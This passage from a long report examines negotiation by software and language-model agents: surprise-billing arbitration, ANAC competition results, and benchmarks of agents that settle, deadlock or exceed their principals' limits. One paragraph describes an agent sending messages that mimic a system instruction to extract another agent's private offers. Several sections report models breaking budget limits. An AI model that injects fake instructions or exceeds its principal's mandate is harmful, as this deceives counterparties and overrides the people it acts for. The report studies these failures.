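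The official documents don't establish that automated filing contributed to the volume. CMS's reports for 2025 mention automated checks in the government's portal, but no automation by the parties. According to the American College of Radiology's summary, the government attributes the high volume to low first payments, a lack of real negotiation, shutdowns after court rulings, and ineligible claims. About 20 clerks, each spending ten minutes on a case, could submit even 954 filings by hand in an eight-hour day.

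This record is more worrying when applied to AI agents. In 2025, filing still took paperwork, a $115 fee and web forms designed for one case at a time, yet companies filed millions of disputes. Agents that could file for a few cents would face even fewer obstacles. But software could also make it inexpensive for the other side to answer every notice, which insurers' staff apparently failed to do.

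### The 2026 rule

In May 2026 the government issued a rule meant to encourage negotiation and make arbitration cheaper, two aims that partly conflict.

The first change cut the administrative fee for each side from $115 to $15 for disputes filed since June 11, 2026. This lowers the two sides' combined costs by $200 per dispute and, by Bazerman and Farber's formula, narrows the range of possible settlements by the same amount.

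Cutting the fee from $115 to $15 also makes smaller bills worth disputing. Suppose again that the arbitrator charges $400 and the provider wins 85% of the time. At the old fee, filing cost the provider $175 on average ($115 plus a 15% chance of paying the $400), so it was worthwhile only if winning would bring at least $206 more than the insurer was offering. At the new fee, $88 is enough. Hananoki, Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Federal IDR Process Overhaul Finalized*, cite a projection that the lower fee will increase disputes by 30%. For negotiations that began on or after November 1, new batching rules let a filer combine up to 50 related items in one dispute, which should lower the cost per item further.

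The changes to negotiation are more promising but weaker than the government first proposed. A side that wants to negotiate will have to send a notice with a price through a federal portal. The other side must reply by the 15th business day and state whether it thinks the bill is eligible and whether the facts are right. This should catch some ineligible claims before anyone pays a fee, and it leaves another 15 business days for talks.

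But the reply doesn't have to include a price. After commenters objected that negotiations are private, the government dropped a plan to require a counteroffer or an acceptance. A missed reply may lead to government enforcement, but it doesn't delay arbitration or stop either side from filing. An insurer could therefore comply by sending an automatic message and never bargain. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, exchanging offers before the last chance to settle reduced disputes, but those offers were binding in the arbitration that followed. An insurer learns much less from an opening price that the provider can later replace.

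The reply requirement isn't in force yet, so it has had no effect. According to CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rules Implementation Timeline Guide* (2026), the portal's negotiation functions are expected in spring 2027, and the new duties will apply to negotiations that start at least 90 days after CMS announces them. The portal, called the Gateway, opened in November 2026. It replaces the single-case web forms with one place to start and track disputes, which may make bulk filing easier (Vaidya, 2026, *Feds unveil portal to track No Surprises disputes*). In Crowell & Moring's *Web Portal Aids Transparency in No Surprise Billing Disputes*, a lawyer who advises insurers called the changes "improvements around the edges."

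The effect of the fee cut is also still unclear. *HHS adds new IDR entity as surprise billing disputes surge* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the government approved a 17th arbitration company in September 2026 as disputes surged, but the surge began before the cut. MoneyGeek counts 1,433,289 new disputes from January to May 2026, when both sides still paid $115, a monthly rate 25% above the previous half-year's. Once negotiations go through the portal, the government will at least be able to count how many end without arbitration.

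## Results of automated negotiation competitions

Researchers were testing programs that bargain with each other long before language models could negotiate. The main record of this work comes from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run every year since 2010 (ANAC, 2026). It began with seven participants and has had more than 850 in total, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026). Most entries, including the winners, have followed hand-written rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024).

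In a typical match, two agents bargain over several issues at once, such as price and delivery date. One makes an offer, and the other can accept it, make a counteroffer or walk away. They take turns until they agree, one leaves or time runs out. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible deal, and usually can't see the other's. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) adds that these preferences stay fixed during the negotiation.

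A competition agent has no principal who could change its instructions. Its only mandated limit is its reservation value, so the competitions can't produce a mandate conflict. They can show whether agents find a deal that both sides would prefer, and whether they refuse deals that are worse than no deal.

### Making it worthwhile to leave

In the first competition, agents that failed to agree got nothing, so even a poor deal was better than leaving. The organisers added discounting in 2011, and in 2012 they added reservation values, which agents receive if there is no deal.

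Suppose an agent has a reservation value of 0.3, and everything, including that value, loses half its worth over the session. The agent gets 0.30 if it leaves at the start, but only 0.15 if it waits until time runs out. If it sees no prospect of a good deal, it should reject an opening offer worth 0.25 and leave immediately.

The rules no longer reward speed. Under ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), agents that don't agree get their reservation values whether one of them walked out in the second round or both kept negotiating until the deadline. A high score in this league is therefore no evidence that an agent leaves promptly when it can't get an acceptable deal.

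ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) came closest to the uncertainty in the machine sale, because each agent knew the other's utility function but not its reservation value. The agents in the machine sale likewise know that one side wants a high price and the other a low one, but not whether the bargaining zone is empty.

### How quickly to concede

Many agents decide how much to ask for by looking at the clock. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described the standard rule in 1998. If *t* is the share of the time that has passed, the agent has by then given up a share

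*F*(*t*) = *t*<sup>1/*e*</sup>

of everything it is willing to concede. An agent with *e* below 1 is called "Boulware", after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to haggle. With *e* = 0.2, the agent has given up 3% at half time and 59% when 90% of the time has passed. An agent with *e* = 2 is a "conceder", and has given up 71% at half time.

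Suppose the seller's agent opens at $1,000 and may go down to $900, while the buyer's agent opens at $900 and may go up to $1,000. They trade when their prices meet. In the last column, gains are assumed to lose half their value over the session.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Time used | Gains without discounting (seller, buyer) | Gains with discounting (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
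| Boulware | Boulware | 87% | $50, $50 | $27, $27 |
| Boulware | Conceder | 70% | $84, $16 | $52, $10 |
| Conceder | Conceder | 25% | $50, $50 | $42, $42 |

Without discounting, a Boulware agent, which concedes slowly, gets at least as much as a conceder would against either opponent. With discounting, it gets more against both, but two Boulware agents together keep only $55 of the $100, while two conceders keep $84. Choosing a concession speed is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. A Boulware agent eventually gives way, so the other side can concede slowly too, whereas a principal facing a rigid mandate does better to be flexible.

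That holds only if there is enough time. Suppose the seller's agent may go no lower than $945, the buyer's may go no higher than $955, and the limit is 20 turns. On turn 18 the buyer's agent offers about $932, and on turn 19 the seller's agent asks for about $957. The buyer's agent can only accept or let the time run out. Since $957 is above its limit, the deal fails, although both agents could have accepted any price from $945 to $955. With 100 turns, the same two agents would settle just below $950 on turn 99, because their last concessions would come in smaller steps.

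Agents that concede slowly have done well in the competition. HardHeaded, the 2011 winner, gave up little until shortly before the deadline. SAC Agent, one of two winners in 2025, still used a time-based concession rule, but Aydoğan and colleagues report that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to learn how fast to concede.

### When to accept, and what the other side wants

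An agent also needs a rule for accepting offers. ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* includes a simple example agent that accepts any offer worth at least 0.8 to it. Two copies of this agent could never agree on the price of the machine, because each would need $80 of the $100 surplus. Their programmer would have created a deadlock unintentionally, much as two principals do when each reserves $60.

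A more common rule is to accept an offer if it is better than the one the agent is about to make. This works well as long as the agent keeps conceding. If it plans to ask for $985 until the end, it will refuse $940 on the last turn even if its floor is $930. A second rule fixes this by having the agent accept any permitted offer shortly before the deadline, but an opponent that expects this can hold out. Under combined rules, the agent follows the first rule for most of the session. Near the deadline, it also accepts an offer that is at least as good as anything it still expects to receive, judging by the other side's recent offers.

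*Effective acceptance conditions in real-time automated negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2014) compared rules for when to accept an offer, using many bidding strategies and scenarios. Combined rules did better than simple ones. These tests are old and did not include language models, but an AI agent whose mandate gives only a floor still has no instruction about when a permitted offer is good enough to accept.

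Many agents also estimate the other side's preferences from its offers. Some use a frequency model, which counts how often the opponent asks for each option. If a buyer changes the price in every offer but always asks for delivery by Friday, the delivery date probably matters a lot to the buyer. The seller's agent can then offer Friday delivery in return for a higher price. In tests from the early 2010s, Baarslag and colleagues found that simple counting often did as well as more elaborate statistical models.

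Opponent models help most when the two sides have different priorities, and least when they disagree only about price. They can't produce a deal when no terms are acceptable to both sides.

### The Boulware agent's zeros

The 2026 league asked entrants to mislead the other side's opponent model while getting a good deal. In its example, Anna and Bart divide a fruit basket. Anna prefers cherries but pretends to love bananas, Bart's favourite, so that giving him the bananas looks like a concession.

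An agent's score has two parts. The first is its advantage:

(*u*(*o*) − *r*) / (*u*<sub>max</sub> − *r*)

Here *u*(*o*) is the agent's utility from the outcome, *r* is its reservation value and *u*<sub>max</sub> is its utility from the best possible deal. A seller who would accept as little as $900 and could get at most $1,000 has an advantage of 0.4 at a price of $940. The second part is a share of one extra point, which the two agents divide in proportion to the accuracy of their opponent models. If the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.6, the agents get 0.6 and 0.4 of the point.

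Before the submission deadline, the organisers ran test tournaments among a few agents. These are the results of one from May 7, in which each agent took part in 280 negotiations, from SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026):

| Agent | Mean score | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 5,075 | 0 | 6,401 | 10,000 |
| Default agent | 4,862 | 2,600 | 4,559 | 7,097 |
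| Linear (concedes at a steady rate) | 4,839 | 0 | 4,983 | 9,802 |
| Agent21045 | 4,440 | 2,361 | 4,559 | 5,776 |
| Conceder | 4,247 | 0 | 3,018 | 8,728 |

The Boulware agent had the highest mean score, although at least a quarter of its scores were zero. It bases its offers only on elapsed time and has no opponent model, so under the rules it gets none of the extra point and its score is just its advantage. The advantage is zero if there is no deal or if the deal is worth exactly the reservation value. The agent's zeros probably mean that it failed to reach a deal, but some may be deals at the reservation value, because the conceder, which should miss few deals, also had a lower quartile of zero.

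The default agent's lowest score was 446, so it apparently reached a deal every time, including against the Boulware agent. If so, the Boulware agent's failures must have come against its other opponents. The number of negotiations in these runs adds up only if every agent also played itself, so those opponents included its own copy.

The Boulware agent's lead of 213 points is too small to mean much, because its scores varied so widely that chance could easily shift its mean by 270 points or more. In nine test runs with nearly the same agents between March and May, the Boulware agent came first three times and the default agent six times. The difference in the spread of scores is much clearer and would matter to a principal with only one machine to sell.

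### The same agent against a different field

The default agent did far worse against the agents that people submitted. It came last out of 40 in ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results*, the closing leaderboard before the official final.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. The default agent never scored more than 5,000 in this run, while nearly all the others scored above 9,000 at least once. That fits a scale on which the advantage and the extra point count for up to 5,000 each and the default agent gets nothing for concealment. But if it had received half of the extra point every time, its mean would have risen only from 1,245 to about 3,750, and it would still have ranked 36th. At least a quarter of its scores were zero, and in another run with 40 agents at least half were. The same code apparently found a deal every time in the May run shown above, but it often failed to find one against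 these opponents.

On this scale, two agents with equally good opponent models would each earn 2,500 points even if they reached no deal. The median score of OverlapConceder, the agent that came 26th, was 2,591, so about half of its negotiations earned it little more than a failure would have. The extra point may even encourage stubbornness, because an agent that keeps repeating one offer reveals little about its preferences. The leaderboard doesn't show in how many of these negotiations a worthwhile deal was possible.

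Four of the 40 agents made the opposite mistake at least once, accepting a deal that was worse for them than no deal. Their lowest scores were negative, which is possible only after such a deal. Agent360's lowest score was −18,800, and it came 36th although its median was higher than that of many agents ranked above it. A simple check on its acceptances, like Liu's, would have prevented this.

The 2025 league also suggests that rankings depend on the opponents. Of the 12 finalists, UfunATAgent ranked 11th in the qualifying round but third in the final (ANAC, *ANL 2025*, 2025). In that league, a "center" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents in turn, and its score depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, the center agent played a job hunter who talked to several employers and kept only the best offer.

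Some agents planned for future deals, while others treated each negotiation as the last. Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance, but two of the top three agents ignored them. Planning ahead was difficult because the number of possible combinations grew exponentially. RUFL, a joint winner, estimated the value of future deals but looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

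### Who pays for a failed deal

Ranking agents by average score can reward one that often fails to reach a deal. Suppose each negotiation divides a $100 surplus. An agent that gets $80 in 65% of its negotiations and nothing in the rest averages $52, so it ranks above an agent that always gets $50. Its opponents average only $13, so the two sides together average $65, compared with $100 for the second agent, and the tournament's scoring has no penalty for the $35 difference.

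Organisers can measure this loss. In 2022 they assessed each agent's own utility and social welfare (the sum of both sides' utilities), according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), an account of one of the entries. In 2025 they assessed how close the deals came to the Nash bargaining solution. The 2026 score counts only the agent's own advantage and its success at concealment.

Real principals would also react to the results. A supplier who keeps losing deals to a stubborn purchasing agent can start selling to someone else, but tournament agents have to play every opponent. The 2026 rules forbid agents to store anything between negotiations, so a stubborn agent can't acquire a bad reputation.

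#### Factories that need their deliveries

In the Supply Chain Management League, an agent can lose money by failing to reach a deal. Each agent runs a simulated factory that buys materials, turns them into products and sells them, negotiating with several suppliers or customers at the same time. Some contracts at the two ends of the chain are fixed in advance. An agent that doesn't buy enough materials can't deliver the products it has promised and has to pay a penalty. Goods perish at the end of each simulated day in the "OneShot" track, while factories in the "Standard" track can store them at a cost and negotiate delivery dates.

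Cautious agents did well in the 2025 OneShot track, where three agents tied for first place. One prioritized limiting losses over seeking profit, another estimated market conditions and adjusted its demands, and the third divided the surplus proportionally to agree quickly. The 2024 winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, still had the highest score, but the lowest of the three was only 0.2% behind. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that in volatile markets, robustness and low costs often beat complex models of the opponent.

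AS0, which won the Standard track, used price floors based on the expected costs of production and storage. These floors rule out only contracts that would lose money, unlike the seller's $960 limit in the machine sale. AS0's win is therefore evidence for limits that match the reservation value, but not for stricter ones.

The 2026 leaderboards in ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results* show how much the setting matters. In the OneShot track, the middle half of the leader's scores fell between 10,250 and 10,969. One reason for this narrow range is that a factory with several partners can make up for a failed negotiation with one by dealing with another. Two of the 2025 winners came third and fifth out of 21.

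Results in the Standard track varied much more. The leader averaged 8,798, with a lower quartile of 6,477 and a minimum of −6,309. A factory seems to break even at a score of 10,000, so even the best agent often lost money. Most of its rivals had similar minimums, which suggests that some simulated markets were bad for everyone. AS0 came tenth of 22 in this track.

#### Agents that bargain with people

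The Human-Agent Negotiation League returned in 2026 after a 2025 pilot in which conference visitors completed 1,456 negotiations with software agents. The agents exchange text messages and formal offers with their partners. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, they may first face language models that imitate people with various personalities, before qualifying and final rounds with human participants recruited online. Entrants can write code or adjust a language model's prompts. Writing prompts was the main task in a separate competition at MIT.

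*Tournament 19180 Results* is ANAC's closing leaderboard from the online stage, in which agents apparently negotiated with simulated people. Closerv22 led with 5,948 points, and the default agent came last with 2,500. Of the 23 agents listed, 13 scored zero in at least a quarter of their negotiations and the maximum of 10,000 in at least another quarter. Most of the zeros are probably failed deals. The many perfect scores suggest some of the simulated people gave in completely, which real people would probably do less often.

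Each agent negotiated only 24 times, so the ranking is mostly noise. Chance could easily move Closerv22's mean by 850 points, nearly enough to drop it to tenth place. The agents that came first and second in an earlier run came 19th and 23rd in this one, although their version numbers were the same.

ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that the league ended on August 20 with winners in two categories, one for the agent's own advantage and one for how its human partners perceived it. An agent that wins by exhausting its partner might do well in the first category but would have trouble in the second. These official results are not based on this table.

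None of these leagues lets an agent consult anyone during a negotiation. That may change in 2027, when the competition adds a league in which an agent and a human negotiate as a team against a third party, and the organisers score the team's result.

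## Experiments on whether language models settle or walk away

Most agents in the competitions follow rules that a programmer can read in advance, but a language model gets its limits as text, and testing is the only way to learn whether it will respect them, notice that no deal is possible, or find a deal when there is one. Researchers have run many such tests since 2025. In these tests, as in the competitions, an agent's limit nearly always equals its reservation value, so the results provide little evidence about mandate conflicts.

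### When no deal is possible

Zhu and colleagues screened 232 language models with the *PieArena* exercise about the sale of a site, in which the two sides have incompatible requirements for its use. Each model played against itself six times. 149 models (64%) never made a deal, and the other 83 agreed at least once to a sale that one side had ruled out at any price. Zhu and colleagues describe two typical mistakes, which are to keep haggling over the price and to hide the conflict behind wording that a lawyer would reject.

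Any negotiation that ended without an agreement counted as a success in this test, even if the pair haggled until its six rounds ran out instead of walking away. Six attempts are also too few to reliably detect rare mistakes. A model that wrongly agrees one time in ten would still have a 53% chance of passing (0.9<sup>6</sup>). Some models may have passed because they seldom complete any deal. In a second test, about a job offer where good deals were available, only 20 of the 149 models reached a valid deal that benefited both sides in all six attempts.

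In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two models with a program. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, gives this program a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. A language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Each of the 13 models tested bargained over a price 1,800 times, and in 600 of those negotiations no price fell within both sides' limits.

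Twelve of the models never agreed to a deal in any of the 600 hopeless negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed once. To avoid a deal, a model only had to stay within its own limit, because the program never goes beyond its own. Three simple formulas, which concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit each time, also made no deals, even though they don't assess whether a deal is possible.

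Recognising a hopeless negotiation is a separate skill from avoiding a false agreement. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an agent identified that no deal was possible and ended the talks itself. The models varied on this measure, although their rates of false agreement were almost identical. The other hopeless negotiations ended when the program walked away or the rounds ran out.

*The Automated but Risky Game*, by a different team whose first author is also called Zhu, gives examples of agents that don't leave. Zhu and colleagues had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, with five budget levels for the buyer. In deadlocks, buyer agents often kept asking for discounts until the rounds ran out. Deadlocks were most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The lowest budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so no price could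 satisfy both limits. Many of these deadlocks were probably failures to leave, and the principals lost only time.

Asking again can make sense, since buyers in this test faced no penalty for another round and a stated minimum may be a bluff. In a *PieArena* exercise about a contractor's price, a judge model found between 12 and 50 false claims per 100 messages, depending on who was negotiating. An agent that takes every "final" price at face value would walk out on sellers who could still go lower. If it discounts all such claims, it needs another reason to stop, such as a penalty for each round.

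Zhang and colleagues added a cost for waiting in a smaller test. Seven models made a series of purchases for a company that started with some cash and paid a fixed amount for each purchase period and each round of talks. Five of the models never went bankrupt and finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 finished with $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, finished with $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Slow talks, bad prices and missed deals all affected these balances, so they don't show how much the waiting alone cost.

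### When a possible deal is lost

After screening, *PieArena* kept 13 models. Each bargained with the other 12 in three exercises where a deal was possible, for 432 negotiations per model. Deal rates ranged from 79% for ERNIE-4.5 to 97% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models weren't always more likely to reach a deal. In the exercise about the contractor's price, GPT-5 reached a deal 99% of the time, but GPT-5.2, released four months later, did so only 88% of the time.

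People also sometimes fail to reach a deal with these agents. Zhu and colleagues had business students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course, in one exercise about the price of a property and another about a job. They reached a deal in 82 of 89 property negotiations and 51 of 55 job negotiations, so about 8% failed overall. The students had an extra reason to agree, since completed deals gave them a chance at a $200 prize.

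The models in TERMS-Bench did better, closing between 95.1% and 99.9% of the possible deals if GPT-4o-mini is excluded. Much of this success came from the program they faced, which usually moves towards its own limit with each new offer. Even a formula that concedes only 1% of its remaining room per offer reached a deal 92% of the time. Two language models that each wait for the other to move don't get this help, and neither does an agent that faces a rigid mandate.

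#### Ruthless and friendly agents

GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, far fewer than the formula. This matters because the largest competition between language-model negotiators ran entirely on that model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent then bargained with every other agent over a lease, a job and the price of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations. Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance from 0 to 100.

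Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in every type of negotiation but earned less from each deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, the extra deals more than made up for the lower earnings per deal. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report the same overall advantage in the chair negotiation, which most resembles the machine sale. Dominant agents earned more per deal, and dominance had no clear effect on how often they reached one.

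MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the final version of the study with more than 180,000 negotiations, describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win with ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to earn much overall. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value. An agent with a firm limit may therefore lose fewer deals if it presents that limit in a friendly way.

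An agent can close fewer deals without earning less overall if it gains enough from each one. The overall winner of the competition reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates. If an agent with that rate earns $50 per deal, a tougher agent that earns $60 per deal does equally well by closing only 67.5% of its negotiations. As in the software competitions, the other side would bear much of the loss from the failed negotiations.

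The competition has two weaknesses as evidence about toughness. It did not assign warmth at random, so the friendlier instructions may also have been better in other ways. Entrants could also tell their agents when to walk away, and the winning instructions had the agent work out a walkaway point before each negotiation. Some of the failed deals may therefore have been mandate conflicts, in which an entrant set too strict a limit. GPT-4o-mini also misses far more deals than newer models, so the competition probably overstates how often current agents would end in an impasse.

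### When the agent breaks its limit

The average violation rates in the consumer-market study combine easy and hard cases, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a limit gets in the way of a deal. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst model at staying within budget, exceeded its budget in less than 12% of negotiations overall. No buyer agent did so at the two highest budget levels, where the buyer could afford the full retail price, so all of Qwen2.5-7B's violations occurred at the other three levels, at a rate of almost 20%. Seller agents sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of negotiations overall, but Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of negotiations at the lowest budget.

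These models are now mainly of historical interest, and the newer models in TERMS-Bench made far fewer mistakes of this kind. Zhang and colleagues counted a critical violation whenever an agent went beyond its own limit, named a price outside the permitted range or made an invalid move. Seven of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, had none in 1,800 negotiations. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, at 2.06%, or about 37 negotiations. GLM-5.1 had about 24 violations. None of these violations led to a deal in a hopeless negotiation, but a different opponent might have accepted one of the forbidden offers.

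The *PieArena* results suggest that poor arithmetic causes many violations. When the negotiation was only about price, the 13 models almost never accepted a deal worse than leaving. GPT-5.2 and ERNIE-4.5 did so about once each. In the other two exercises, an agent had to calculate a deal's value from several terms, such as salary, bonus and start date.

| Model | Calculated its own payoff correctly | Accepted deals worse than leaving |
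|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 3.9% |
| Grok-3 | 15% | 3.0% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 45% | 7.0% |
| The other nine models | 80% to 100% | 0% to 0.4% |

The four models that were worst at calculating their payoffs also accepted the most bad deals. The cause may have been miscalculation rather than disregard for the limit. Ordinary software can do this calculation reliably, so a principal could give the agent a payoff calculator as well as a check on its final decision. A check that only compares the price with a minimum would miss a bad combination of terms.

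### What a deal rate hides

Developers often report an agent's deal rate, the share of its negotiations that end in a deal. This rate counts deals the agent should have refused along with those it should have made. Suppose that a deal within both sides' limits is possible in 80 of 100 negotiations. An agent that closes all 80 and walks away from the other 20 has performed perfectly, and its deal rate is 80%. An agent that closes only 70 of the 80, and breaks its limit to make a deal in 15 of the other 20, has a higher deal rate of 85%.

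Something like this happened in the consumer-market study, where GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B had above-average deal rates as sellers at every budget level and the highest rates of selling below cost. At the lowest budget, every deal had to break at least one side's limit, so the agents should have made no deals. Conversely, an agent that rarely agrees has few opportunities to accept a forbidden deal, and GPT-4o-mini completed few deals as a seller and had the lowest rate of budget violations as a buyer.

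A model's deal rate can stay the same while its deals get worse, as happened with GPT-4.1 in *PieArena*. The paper tested each model with and without an additional set of tools for tracking the negotiation and planning its next move. In the exercises with several terms, GPT-4.1 reached a deal 96.5% of the time in both conditions, but the share of its deals that were worse than walking away was 10.4% with the tools and 3.2% without them.

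A deal rate also doesn't measure the terms of the deals reached. The table shows selected results from TERMS-Bench. The surplus column includes only negotiations in which a deal was possible, and counts those that failed as zero.

| Agent | Possible deals reached | Share of the surplus won | Negotiations with a critical violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 1.3% |
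| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.1% |
| Formula that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0% |

Doubao and the formula have the highest deal rates here, but Claude Opus 4.6 won far more for its principal. GLM-5.1 lost about one in twenty possible deals but made up for it with better terms in the rest. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of 192 business purchases, yet about a third of the deals it made lost money, so a low deal rate doesn't prove caution either.

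Averages over completed deals have the opposite flaw, because they ignore failures. *PieArena* reports that the planning tools significantly improved the joint result of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargaining over a job, from 75% to 86% of the maximum. But the two copies reached a valid deal in all 20 negotiations without the tools and in only 12 of 20 with them. If failures count as zero, the joint result fell from 75% to 52%. In some of the eight failures, the agents may have agreed but submitted different terms, since a deal counted only if both submitted exactly the same terms.

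To judge whether an agent settles and leaves correctly, a principal needs separate results for negotiations where a deal was possible and those where it wasn't. When a deal was possible, the surplus the agent won, counting failures as zero, is more informative than the deal rate. When no deal was possible, the useful figures are how often the agent itself ended the talks and how many rounds it took. Forbidden offers should count as violations even if the other side refused them. These measures are not difficult to record, but most published tests report only some of them.

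### Fixed messages, checks in code and better information

One proposed remedy is to give agents a fixed set of moves. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines such a set for Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different companies exchange messages. An agent can make an offer, accept one, or reject one and leave, but it must give a reason code if it leaves. A separate program can check each message before the other agent receives it and send back any that break the rules.

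The experiment used two fairly small Llama models, with 30 negotiations for each version. Two agents had to divide two goods, and each valued a different good more highly. Giving each agent all of its preferred good was worth 400 points in total, and splitting both goods equally was worth 300.

| Model | Version | Deals reached | Share of the 400 points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
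| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after correction) | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

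The shares and standard deviations (in percentage points) cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal. The correction came from reading the smaller model's three failed conversations. In two, the agents had agreed, but the scoring program didn't count these deals because the agents hadn't written "ACCEPT" in the expected way. The fixed format therefore added perhaps one deal out of 30 for this model, and at most two for the other. Its more useful effect may be that both sides can tell whether they have a deal.

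This experiment can't show whether an explicit exit move helps agents leave, because every negotiation had many possible deals and failure was worth nothing. The format also requires an agent to give a reason if it twice in a row makes an offer that is worse for itself than the one before. That rule would need changing for a simple price negotiation, where every concession is worse for the agent that makes it, because it would discourage the concessions that prevent deadlock. A strict format didn't prevent failure in a harder task, where three agents had to agree exactly on how to divide five jobs and succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

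#### What a check can and can't do

The evidence for checks in code is stronger when the aim is to prevent forbidden deals. Liu's check on binding actions removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. The checks by Albayaydh and Zhao covered the form and order of messages, and made the results more consistent without improving the average much. Neither kind of check makes the agent leave. An agent whose acceptances are repeatedly blocked may keep haggling, so the principal also needs a rule that ends the talks after a certain number of blocked attempts or rounds.

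Strict format checks can also destroy good deals. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 submitted its final answer in exactly the required format only 68% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 62%. They often added an explanation to terms that were otherwise correct. The researchers' software could repair such answers, and Opus still reached a deal about 94% of the time. A platform that rejected every irregular message might have lost many of these deals at the last step. A better platform would return the message with an explanation and let the agent try again, as Albayaydh and Zhao's program does.

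Planning tools have mixed effects on whether agents reach a deal. In *PieArena*, the tools keep private notes on what the other side seems to want and mark each suspected limit as stated or guessed, which should help an agent avoid mistaking a wish for an absolute requirement. But in job negotiations between two copies of the same model, the 13 models together reached 240 valid deals out of 260 without the tools and 222 with them. Against other models, Claude Opus 4.5 closed slightly more deals with the tools, while Grok-3's deal rate fell from 93% to 87%. Having better notes seems to make some agents hold out for better terms.

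#### Telling agents more about each other

A platform could also give agents better information. Zhang and colleagues first gave the tested model a mathematically correct estimate of the program's hidden limit, urgency and style, updated each round. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its usual result and that of a calculated near-optimal strategy. When they gave it the true values instead, the gap disappeared. Grok 4.20 also closed its gap almost completely. GPT-4o-mini barely improved even with the true values, so it apparently couldn't use the information.

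Strong models would therefore gain much more from certified limits than from good guesses. That gain is measured as the surplus won by one side, though, and an agent that knows the other side's true limit can demand nearly all of it. One of the best performers at claiming value in the MIT competition got this information by deception. It sent messages that imitated a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and best final offers and promising that the answer would stay hidden. A platform that certifies limits would probably do better to reveal only whether they overlap.

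Conversation can make agents bargain worse even without such tricks. In TERMS-Bench, the program's messages sometimes gave honest hints about its bargaining style and sometimes gave almost none. All 13 models won less of the surplus when they had the hints, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for nine. Friendly wording led them to concede too much, and pressure made their behaviour erratic. A model that receives only the other side's formal offers might bargain better, but it would lose any explanation of why the other side can't accept a term.

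#### Agents may not respond to a fallback as intended

Theories of fallbacks assume that agents understand the incentives and respond to them. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth, because a bid affects only whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. Llama 4 Scout, whose item was worth 90, bid 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

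Both models always won the item, because the next bidder valued it at only 65. If that bidder had valued it at 85, a bid of 75 would have missed a worthwhile purchase. If the next bid had been 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss. The same could happen when a mandate calls for sealed prices or final offers after a deadlock. A principal that replaces its agent's model would need to test the new model under the fallback procedure, even if the procedure hasn't changed.

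## Trials that vary the agent's authority to decide or consult

Several trials from 2026 measure how well flexible authority works for language models, though in most of them the principal is simulated and replies immediately.

### Users who advise, approve or stay silent

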